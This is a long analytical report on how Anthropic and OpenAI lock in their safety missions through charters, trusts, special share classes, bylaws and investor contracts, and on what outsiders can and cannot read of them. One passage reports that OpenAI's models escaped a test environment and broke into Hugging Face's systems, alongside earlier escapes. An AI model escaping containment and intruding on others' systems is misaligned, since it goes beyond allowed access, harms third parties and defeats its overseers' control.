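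Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. In the S-1, it justified the founders' power by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That claim has some support, since the seven founders left OpenAI around the same time and have stayed together for more than five years. But it depends on who the founders are, and a mission lock is supposed to hold even if the people in charge change their minds.

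Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then he sees it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds support this view. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who has advised the government on national security. Anthropic describes the trust as including expertise in AI safety, but none of the four is best known for work on it. Their experience running or advising important institutions may help them notice that a chief executive is misleading the board. Judging whether a new model is too dangerous to release takes different skills, and they would depend on other people's advice to do it.

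He also thought that, in the S-1, Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Companies have reasons to write cautiously for investors, so the wording is limited evidence of how Anthropic will behave. The wording matters a little more in this case because stockholders may later quote the S-1 to argue that nobody warned them of an expensive safety decision.

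Popular AI is more even-handed about the founders' control. The arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but it also leaves decisions about Claude's safety and acceptable uses to a small group for years. Paying customers and public stockholders would have little influence over those decisions.

Experts told the Associated Press that the structure leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor (not the former director Jay Kreps), expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". For example, she said, competition from Chinese models that answer dangerous questions more readily might tempt Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. The trust agreement could not prevent that by itself. The directors would have to decide that the safeguards were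 worth the lost customers, and the trustees would have to notice if the directors decided otherwise.

There are few precedents. The listed PBCs that Ortutay mentions, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, and neither sells a product that its makers consider a possible threat to humanity. Founder control is much more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter also found that shares in such companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may therefore accept the Class F share without much complaint, but these figures measure returns, not whether founders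 kept their promises to the public.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School who studies unequal voting rights, about what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) had offered one answer, which was to make directors accountable to people with no financial stake in the company. However, the trustees can be overruled by founders and employees who have a financial stake.

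## OpenAI's operating agreement and the terms it summarised

OpenAI publicly described its mission lock four years before Anthropic described its trust, and in more memorable language, but it has never published the full agreement that contained the lock. From 2019 until October 2025, that agreement governed the company through which OpenAI raised money and sold its products. Outsiders knew the agreement mainly from the passages and summaries that OpenAI chose to release.

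The company began as a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, so its first agreement was a partnership agreement rather than an operating agreement. By 2023 OpenAI had moved the business into an LLC, OpenAI Global, whose operating agreement kept the main terms. Outsiders could not read either agreement, so the move made little difference to them.

### The published warning and the missing clauses

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it reproduced a warning, printed in a purple box, from the papers that its investors and employees signed. A lawsuit later revealed an earlier version in a term sheet that Sam Altman emailed to Elon Musk in August 2018. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the warning advised people to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said that nobody could tell what role money would play once artificial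 general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, arrived. The term sheet also put the mission above any obligation to make a profit and specified that the nonprofit's directors owed their duties only to the nonprofit.

OpenAI also told the public that the nonprofit's board controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

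These statements left out most of what an outsider would need to judge how firm the mission lock was. OpenAI did not publish the lower caps it expected for later investors, or explain who could change the caps or the clause that put the mission first. The caps' details were still secret in October 2025, when the nonprofit gave up its right to the profits above them in return for 26% of the new company and a warrant. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that nobody could fully assess that exchange without the old cap figures.

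Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, saw the term sheet in 2018 and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to argue that investors weren't focused on their returns. He had a point, since a cap of 100 times their investment would hardly bother most investors. But the clause on duties was unusual, because it stated that the directors in control owed investors nothing.

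### A profit cap that rose every year

Press reports in 2023 revealed that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had apparently not announced the change.

Suppose an investor put $1 million into the first round and, without a cap, would receive $300 million in profits. Under the original cap, the investor keeps $100 million and the nonprofit gets $200 million. After four increases, the cap is about 207 times the investment, and the nonprofit gets about $93 million. From the seventh increase on, the cap exceeds $300 million and the nonprofit gets nothing.

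A cap that rises this fast can grow faster than the investment it is supposed to limit. US shares have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run, so few investors in an ordinary company would ever reach it. But OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026, so some of its investors might well have reached even the higher cap. The nonprofit would still have received less money, and later, than under the lower one.

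OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had capped its investors' profits. It may have had a legitimate reason for the change, since it needed enormous sums and investors could demand better terms. The nonprofit controlled the company, so its board presumably agreed to it. But the money above the cap was meant to benefit the public, and the public could not learn from the 2019 announcement that its share had shrunk.

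### The documents OpenAI refused to release

For years OpenAI's nonprofit stated in its tax returns that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy. WIRED asked for them in December 2023, a few weeks after the board had dismissed and reinstated Altman. OpenAI supplied a financial statement that omitted most of its operations and refused to release the other documents. Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company's policy on releasing documents had changed in 2022, in line with industry practice.

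OpenAI probably broke no law by refusing. The tax form asks charities whether and how they make these documents available, and a charity may answer that it doesn't. But outsiders had treated the statement as a standing promise. OpenAI withdrew it without telling them, and they found out only when somebody asked for the documents.

Outsiders could still get the 2015 certificate of incorporation that OpenAI had filed in California. Losing access to the conflict-of-interest policy mattered more, because Altman had many personal investments and outsiders could no longer tell what he had to disclose to the board or when he had to stay out of a decision. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its policy in September 2026. By the campaign's count, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market by then. One of them, Adam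 D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.

### The exit and equity papers

OpenAI's employees didn't understand some of the documents they had signed. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company or risk losing their vested equity. The equity was pay they had already earned, and for some it was most of what they owned. Those who signed were also forbidden to mention the ban, so they couldn't warn their colleagues.

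Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published leaked papers, including the founding documents of the holding company for employees' equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023. These documents let the company reduce a former employee's stake to nothing, or bar them from the sales that were the only practical way to turn the equity into cash. Employees had missed this power, and Altman may have too, since executives often sign documents without reading them closely.

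The holding company was probably Aestas LLC. Its company agreement (OpenAI, 2023) also bars any transfer that would oblige Aestas to register its interests under US securities law. Private companies routinely include such a clause, but it also helps keep the papers confidential, because registration would have made them public.

OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban. The papers had little to do with the nonprofit's control or the profit cap, but they affected how likely outsiders were to hear about either. If a safeguard changes in a private agreement, former employees are among the few people who can reveal it, and OpenAI's had millions of dollars to lose. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan later wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest.

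### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Litigation uncovered more of OpenAI's files than journalists had. Although Musk had given the nonprofit about $38 million, he had to ask in 2023 to see how it was organised. In text messages that May, he and Altman arranged for Musk's lawyer to visit OpenAI's headquarters and review documents on its structure and its relationship with Microsoft. Musk sued the following February and attached the nonprofit's 2015 certificate to his complaint.

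The case went to trial in April 2026, and the court made the exhibits public as the trial went on. The Verge listed them as they appeared. Those concerned with governance included:

- the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation
- a certificate for a public benefit corporation, dated September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company
- the 2018 term sheet
- the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that is not a charter in the legal sense
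- the nonprofit's tax returns for 2016 and 2017
- a list of facts that both sides accepted

The emails around these documents show the founders worried about locks from the start. In November 2015 Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They told Musk they feared he would keep such control whatever he intended at the time.

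The exhibits only partly showed who could amend the mission terms. The term sheet put the mission first, but term sheets summarise deals and seldom contain the full amendment clause. The certificate is more useful. Delaware normally lets the board of a nonprofit without voting members amend its certificate by itself, subject to charity law, and OpenAI's nonprofit did change its purpose. The 2015 certificate committed it to "seek to open source" its technology when applicable, while the later wording committed it to seek to "distribute" the technology, which it can do by selling subscriptions. The Verge pairs the later wording with the 2015 date, probably by mistake, so anyone relying on its description would miss the change.

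The trial also revealed that, since October 2025, the bylaws of the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group, have required two-thirds of its nonemployee directors to agree before the chief executive can be dismissed. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, which is how the board dismissed Altman in 2023. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (Drecksler, 2026) describes an analysis of the change by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk.

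Drecksler adds that Altman would need only two supporters besides himself to survive, which is hard to reconcile with the rule as he describes it. At the time of the trial, six of the seven voting directors were not employees, so four votes would have been enough to dismiss Altman, and he would have needed three supporters. Two would suffice only if his own vote counted. The bylaws must specify whether it does, but readers can't tell from a second-hand summary.

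The rule may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. OpenAI Group's board has since grown to nine, eight of whom are not employees, so dismissing the chief executive now takes six votes. But the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can replace OpenAI Group's directors. Its own board has eleven members if nobody has left since September. If it still decides by simple majority, six of them could install directors willing to dismiss the chief executive. Two of the six could be Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Christiano, formerly a trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined in September.

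Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. He testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data. Before the trial, outsiders had almost no evidence that the committee used its powers. They still don't know which models it delayed, or why.

A lawsuit gives outsiders a selective view of a company. Each side submits the evidence that helps it, and documents produced in discovery but never used normally stay private. Some of the published messages are also redacted. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers had obtained in discovery. Selective quotation is less of a problem with a certificate or a set of bylaws, because readers can check the whole text once it is in evidence.

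An advisory jury sided with OpenAI against Musk in May 2026, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The exhibits remained public after the ruling.

### The mission in successive tax returns

A charity states its mission in every annual tax return, which gives outsiders a dated record of any changes. OpenAI changed its statement six times in nine years, according to a February 2026 Fortune headline cited in Not For Private Gain. As Willison noted, Anthropic has never been a nonprofit, so it has no such record.

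| Tax year | Mission as OpenAI stated it | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | To advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing a financial return, while openly sharing plans and capabilities | |
| 2022 and 2023 | To build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", without needing a financial return | The promise to share openly had gone, and "safely" was new |
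| 2024 | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | "Safely" and the words on financial return had gone |

OpenAI's 2024 tax return dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. The change made headlines but probably had no legal effect, because the binding statement of a nonprofit's purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. The main clause of OpenAI's certificate already gave the nonprofit's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a further sentence let it support efforts to develop the technology "safely". The new wording in the return is closer to the certificate than the old wording was.

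The removal of the words on financial return is more revealing, because OpenAI had no investors in 2016 and by 2024 had many, who were pressing it to remove the profit cap. The tax returns are better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to describe itself than of what its directors had to do. They are also published late, so the public saw the 2024 wording around the time the restructuring was completed.

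### Who can change the Foundation's power now

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The certificate for OpenAI Group followed on 28 October. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, it is 30 pages long and authorises 17,870,000,001 shares of common stock. The single share above the round number is probably the Class N share, which gives the Foundation its power over the board.

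The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) quotes the charter's protections. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or create most other stock that can vote on directors. OpenAI Group also needs approval for any charter or bylaw change that would harm the Class N holder more than others, including changes made through a merger, which Delaware law can otherwise leave uncovered.

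The other stockholders therefore cannot take the Foundation's power away, but the Foundation's board can give it up. Under the memorandum, that board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock. The attorney general gets advance notice of a change of control, but the public has no right to it. Nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so largely the same people could propose a change on one board and approve it on the other. Their duties differ between the two roles, and they must attend annual training on the difference. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the roles separate.

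OpenAI's public summary correctly states that the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time, but it omits a power that stockholders hold. Not For Private Gain reports that the charter also lets stockholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but directors who put the mission first might still worry about losing their seats.

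That vote would be hard to win. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote, the stockholders other than the Foundation would need about 90% of their combined votes, so they couldn't win without Microsoft. Later share issues have probably cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower the required share of their votes to 86%.

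Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board through Class N. The Foundation would still control appointments after such a sale, but its directors would be easier to remove. Once the buyers joined the other stockholders, the share of that group's votes needed for a removal would fall to 67%. Outsiders assessing how secure the Foundation's directors are should therefore track its ordinary shareholding as well as the Class N share.

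### What can be read and what remains private

| Document | What it governs | Can the public read it? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group's charter | Mission, Class N rights, and the rule that only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Yes | Its board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval for the protected terms |
| OpenAI Group's bylaws | Matters such as the vote to dismiss the chief executive | Known mainly from the trial | Its stockholders, and usually its board, with the Foundation's approval if Class N would suffer |
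| The Foundation's certificate | Charitable purpose | Yes | Normally the Foundation's board |
| Board consent of 15 September 2024 | Powers of the Safety and Security Committee | No | Presumably the Foundation's board |
| Safety contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | The committee's right to approve safety and security actions | No, but California's attorney general is entitled to a copy | Presumably the two parties |
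| Support and Services Agreement | Staff, models and other help for the Foundation | No | Presumably the two parties; ending it needs the Foundation's consent |
| The Foundation's warrant | Extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold | Only in summary | Presumably the two parties |

The most important private papers concern the committee. Directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on "safety and security" issues, but Bracy notes that the charter does not define the phrase. Training a model that is harder to monitor or signing a contract with the military might count. A narrow definition would leave such decisions to the ordinary balancing of interests, while the public clause would look as strong as before. The private contract and the board consent may define the phrase or at least list the committee's powers.

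This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had known about earlier escapes, or whether anyone had a duty to tell it. The campaign also checked 20 commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, in most cases because it had no public evidence either way. It knew of no amendment to OpenAI Group's charter since the restructuring.

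A stock market listing would make more of OpenAI's governance documents public. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, as Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans* reported. Its finance chief told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. By early December, OpenAI had not published the registration statement, called an S-1, which it must do at least 15 days before starting formal presentations to investors.

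Bracy's coalition has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full before any listing. Even if the SEC makes no special demand, OpenAI Group would have to file its bylaws and probably its safety contract with the Foundation, a major stockholder. The board consent of September 2024 is less certain to appear, because it is an internal resolution of the nonprofit that the directors signed before OpenAI Group existed. Investors might then be able to read the contract that gives the committee its approval right, but not the resolution that sets out the committee's powers.

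## What is known of investor agreements and side letters

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release, but a halt costs the company more if an investor's funding depends on continued revenue growth. That condition would appear in the investor's contract rather than in the documents that give the committee its power. Such a contract can weaken a mission lock without amending it.

### How an investor's contract can weaken a lock

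The most direct terms are vetoes, which let an investor block a decision, and consent rights, which require the company to get the investor's approval first. Suppose Ostler AI, the invented company with a mission trust, needs its largest investor's approval for its annual budget. Ostler's directors can vote to double spending on safety tests, but the investor can block the increase by refusing the budget.

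Investors usually want such rights to protect their money, not to attack a mission. The model investors' rights agreement that NVCA (2025) publishes for start-ups lists actions that need approval from the investors' director, such as dismissing senior executives, changing the main business, or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. A board might want to do any of these in a safety emergency. Like NVCA's model voting agreement, the investors' rights agreement uses the charter's definition of a sale of the company as it stood when the parties signed. If stockholders later amend that definition, the private contract keeps the old one, so an outsider who reads only the current charter could be wrong about when the investor's rights apply.

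Other terms can affect a company's decisions without forbidding any of them. If an investor promises Ostler $5 billion once its revenue doubles, the directors can still delay a risky model, but the company could lose the money. An exclusivity clause can leave the company dependent on one supplier, which makes the directors more likely to heed that supplier's objections. Information rights may let an investor learn of a costly decision and lobby the directors before they vote. Conversion rights let holders convert debt or nonvoting shares into voting shares, which changes who can meet a voting threshold. A voting agreement can bind even the mission trust, as Ostler's did when it promised a board seat to the chief executive's nominee.

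Delaware law gives a mission lock some protection from these contracts. In 2024 the legislature confirmed that a company can promise its stockholders to seek their approval before it acts, even if its charter doesn't mention the promise. But nobody can enforce such a promise against the company where it contradicts the charter, so a trust's right to elect directors is safer in the charter than in a private agreement. The rule doesn't help if a contract leaves the right in place but makes it expensive to use. In 2021 the law professor Jill Fisch called this kind of contract "stealth governance", partly because outsiders find it hard to see.

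### Evidence from private equity

The best evidence on side letters comes from private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy companies. A fund's manager signs these letters with individual investors. Critics think managers use them to favour large investors over small ones, while defenders think they are just a way to charge different customers different prices. *Side Letter Governance* (de Fontenay and Nili, 2023) disagrees with both views. The two law professors collected side letters from thirty years of buyout funds by hand and coded the terms of each, and found that some of the most common claims about what the letters contain were wrong. As a remedy, they preferred more standardised documents to a rule that every investor must get the same financial terms.

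Their work is a reason not to assume that every hidden side letter grants a privilege. A public pension fund, for example, may need one because open-records law obliges it to disclose some of what it learns. But the comparison with AI companies is loose, because a buyout fund has no mission lock and its investors rarely supply anything except money. The largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them computing power, so they have more to bargain over. Fund investors also often have a "most favoured nation" clause, which lets them see the terms other investors got and sometimes claim the same ones, but the public has no such clause with an AI company, even one whose mission is to benefit humanity.

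### What competition regulators found

Competition regulators can demand contracts that outsiders never see. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on documents the companies submitted up to September 2024.

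Several of the terms could affect a mission lock. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could advise the AI developer, and in at least one, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Anthropic's trust also has a right to advance notice. A company that depends on an investor for computing power may find the investor's objection hard to ignore, even though a right to notice doesn't include the power to stop a decision.

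One contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud. This commercial term could also affect safety. A cautious developer might want to release a model first to its own customers, whose use it can monitor directly, but under that contract it would have needed the partner's agreement.

More than one partnership also gave the cloud company access to core technology, in some cases with the right to sell it. A mission lock binds the developer but not companies that license its models. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". If the board had shut OpenAI down to protect its mission, Microsoft could have kept developing the technology.

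The remaining terms were mainly commercial, including shares of revenue, discounts on computing, joint work on chips, and promises by the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

The FTC's staff withheld much of what an outsider would need to apply these findings. They redacted the subjects on which one cloud company had a say. They also didn't disclose which partnership had which terms, so a term attributed to "at least one" partnership could be in Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's. Even the staff's statement that Amazon and Google had no votes in Anthropic is sourced to a TIME article that relied on Anthropic's general counsel.

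The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether each partnership amounted to a merger that it could investigate. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence" over a company's policy. In September 2024 the CMA dropped the Amazon–Anthropic case because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined UK market share were too small, so it didn't have to decide how much influence Amazon had. Two months later it concluded that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

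The CMA's March 2025 decision on Microsoft is more relevant to mission locks. It concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control in practice. Throughout that time, OpenAI told the public that its nonprofit's board controlled the business. Both statements can be true, because an investor can have material influence without any votes, but few readers of OpenAI's description of its structure would have expected the CMA's conclusion.

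These findings are also getting old. FTC staff put Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion and Amazon's at $8 billion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Google had invested about $33 billion and Amazon about $18 billion by November 2026. The CMA's conclusion about Google's influence therefore concerned a much smaller investment.

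### What the Google search case disclosed

The terms of Google's stake in Anthropic became public through the US government's lawsuit over Google's dominance of internet search. While the court was considering remedies, the government asked it to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but later dropped the request. Fortune (2026) recounts that court documents showed Google held about 14% of Anthropic and that its contract capped the stake at 15%. Press reports in March 2025 on the same documents added that Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

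The cap on Google's stake is mostly a commercial term, since a nonvoting investor could not elect a director even with 20%. Google's lack of votes and board rights bears directly on the mission lock. In 2024, critics of Anthropic's trust worried that Google might help override it, and they had only the company's word that Google could not vote. The court documents supported the company's statement, but they became public two years after Google first invested, and only because of a dispute about search engines.

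### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI put part of its mission lock into a contract with an investor. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI described this arrangement publicly but did not publish the contract.

In December 2024 the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test that defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits. FTC staff noted reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was capped at $92 billion, so the test may have allowed Microsoft to collect nearly everything it was due before it lost access. Anyone who knew only OpenAI's public definition, which was based on how well a system could do human work, would have expected Microsoft to lose access much sooner.

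OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirms one. The announcement did not define AGI or explain who would choose the panel. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again, so that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on technical progress.

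OpenAI and Microsoft removed a safeguard by amending a contract between themselves. They announced the change, but no law would have required OpenAI, a private company, to do so. Microsoft, a listed company, might have had to report a change of this size, though only for the benefit of its own investors. The other changes are mainly commercial, and the end of exclusivity probably strengthens the mission lock slightly by making OpenAI less dependent on one partner.

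Microsoft may have kept some influence over OpenAI after giving up its board observer seat in 2024, because the companies arranged for it to continue receiving information and to meet regularly with OpenAI.

### The financing contracts in Anthropic's S-1

The public first saw several of Anthropic's investor contracts in its S-1. Besides the investors' rights agreement, Rijo lists five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Broadcom and Google.

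Amazon's main contract covers convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for nonvoting Class N shares. The notes contain a 12% cap, which Rijo summarised as a limit on Amazon's stake, but Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing. The final prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), explains part of the difference. The cap limits how many notes Amazon can convert at a given time, and Amazon also had preferred stock that converted separately. The cap may also use a wider share count than the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, since Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion.

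Amazon can waive the cap, although it chose not to, so the cap does not protect the mission. If Amazon converted every note, it would own 23.6% of the company but still have no general vote.

The term covering sales by Amazon matters more for the lock. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated buyer, according to the cover of Anthropic's S-1. This conversion doesn't change the founders' 50.1% in a general vote, because their Class F share adjusts. It could matter in a vote to override the trust, if the old 85% threshold still applies and the Class F share doesn't count. The table uses the same round numbers as the earlier example, with the founders owning 1.7 billion of 10 billion Class A shares, and assumes that they oppose the override.

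| | Neither Amazon nor Google has sold | Amazon has sold all its shares | Both have sold all their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 10 billion | 11.9 billion | 13.7 billion |
| Founders' part of the votes | 17% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Everyone else's part | 83% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Can everyone else reach 85%? | No | Yes, if nearly all agree | Yes, if nearly all agree |

Sales of about 1.34 billion Class N shares would be enough to end the founders' ability to block the override with their ordinary shares. No one would have to amend anything or ask the trustees. But nearly every other stockholder would still have to take part in the override, which is unlikely in a listed company. Anthropic could prevent this by changing the charter so that Class N shares stay nonvoting after a sale. However, Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on amendments that harm its rights, and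 Amazon and Google probably hold enough Class N shares to block that amendment.

Google's contract can affect Anthropic's mission lock by tying funding to revenue. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure they create. If the target for a year were $60 billion and Anthropic expected to earn $61 billion, delaying one model by a month might cost it the funding, but if it expected $100 billion, the target would hardly matter.

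Anthropic probably needs Google's money less than it once did. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and the company raised more in the listing. Its purchase commitments may now put more pressure on it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. That averages about $27.5 billion a year, or roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These are ordinary commercial commitments, but Anthropic would still owe the money if its board decided to pause development.

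Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring in customers. Lichtenberg reports that sales through their cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that its partners' conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". The warning concerned commercial risks, but a partner that could cut off so much revenue might also influence decisions about safety.

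Broadcom's contract has less to do with the mission. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those Anthropic issues during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. The higher rate could add up to about $1.7 billion a year. This is a commercial term unless the definition of a breach covers something the trust might do, such as replacing most of the directors. Lenders often include a change of control in such definitions, so this one is worth checking.

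Anthropic also blacked out chip prices, several conversion prices, and the amounts of computing capacity that determine when Amazon's further funding becomes available. Chip prices are almost certainly irrelevant to the mission lock. By 17 November, Anthropic had already disclosed that Amazon's notes converted at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The capacity targets could matter in the same way as Google's revenue targets if a pause in development made Anthropic miss them.

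The investors' rights agreement could affect the mission lock more directly because, before the listing, it contained the private list of decisions that needed the consent of the investors' director. Such consent rights normally end when a company lists, leaving investors mainly with the right to have their shares registered for sale. Outsiders can now read the agreement to see whether Anthropic followed this practice.

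Two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, meaning he can vote their shares and they can't take that right back. The proxies affect the mission lock because they determine who casts the charities' votes. If the charities owned 200 million Class A shares between them, for example, he could cast about 440 million votes, including those from the roughly 240 million shares he owns himself. He wouldn't need the other founders' agreement to cast these votes, although he does need it to vote the Class F share.

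In a general vote, the proxies add little to the founders' majority. They would matter more in an override that excluded the Class F share, or after that share lapsed. If other recipients signed similar proxies, the founders could still vote the shares they have pledged to give away after donating them. Anthropic has also put about 847 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund owned by a subsidiary. Delaware law doesn't let a company vote its own shares through a subsidiary, but if the fund gives voting shares to charities, outsiders should check whether those charities sign proxies too.

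### Contracts that may be missing from the filings

Even a long list of exhibits can leave out large contracts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, November 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC that year. The filings described 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in four, only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

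One partner Anthropic did not name was Akamai, a cloud company to which it had committed about $11.6 billion. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave it out, since the contract was an ordinary purchase and small beside total computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Outsiders learned of the contract because Akamai is a listed company with its own duty to report. If Anthropic had made the same deal with a private company, perhaps neither side would have named the other.

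A side letter about voting would be harder to find, because two stockholders can sign one without telling Anthropic, which then could not file it. An investor could also make an oral promise to a director. No search could rule out such a promise, though a leak could reveal one.

Many contracts include an "entire agreement" clause, which can make a hidden side letter less likely. In it, the parties confirm that the document replaces their earlier promises on the subject. An investor would struggle to enforce an older side letter on the same matter, unless the clause made an exception for it. The clause doesn't cover later letters or agreements with other people.

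The listing also gives Anthropic a stronger reason to disclose material contracts. Under the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement omitted a required material fact, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, so their lawyers will have asked the company about side letters before the listing. The lawyers would have looked hardest for promises that could affect the share price, so they might have missed a letter that gave an investor a say over safety research.

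## Whether a promise in a private document can be believed

The lawyers who prepare a listing can read the contracts they know about, but most people who rely on a mission lock can't read the document that contains it. An engineer choosing an employer and a regulator deciding how closely to inspect a company both have to decide how far to trust a promise they haven't read. Economists have studied a closely related problem, and their best-known result is discouraging for companies that keep their locks private.

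### How secrecy weakens a commitment

A contract can change how other people behave because they expect the signatory to keep it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in 1960. Suppose a shop signs a contract that requires it to pay a large penalty if it ever fails to match a competitor's prices. A competitor who knows about the contract has little reason to start a price war. If the shop keeps the contract secret, the competitor will cut prices as before.

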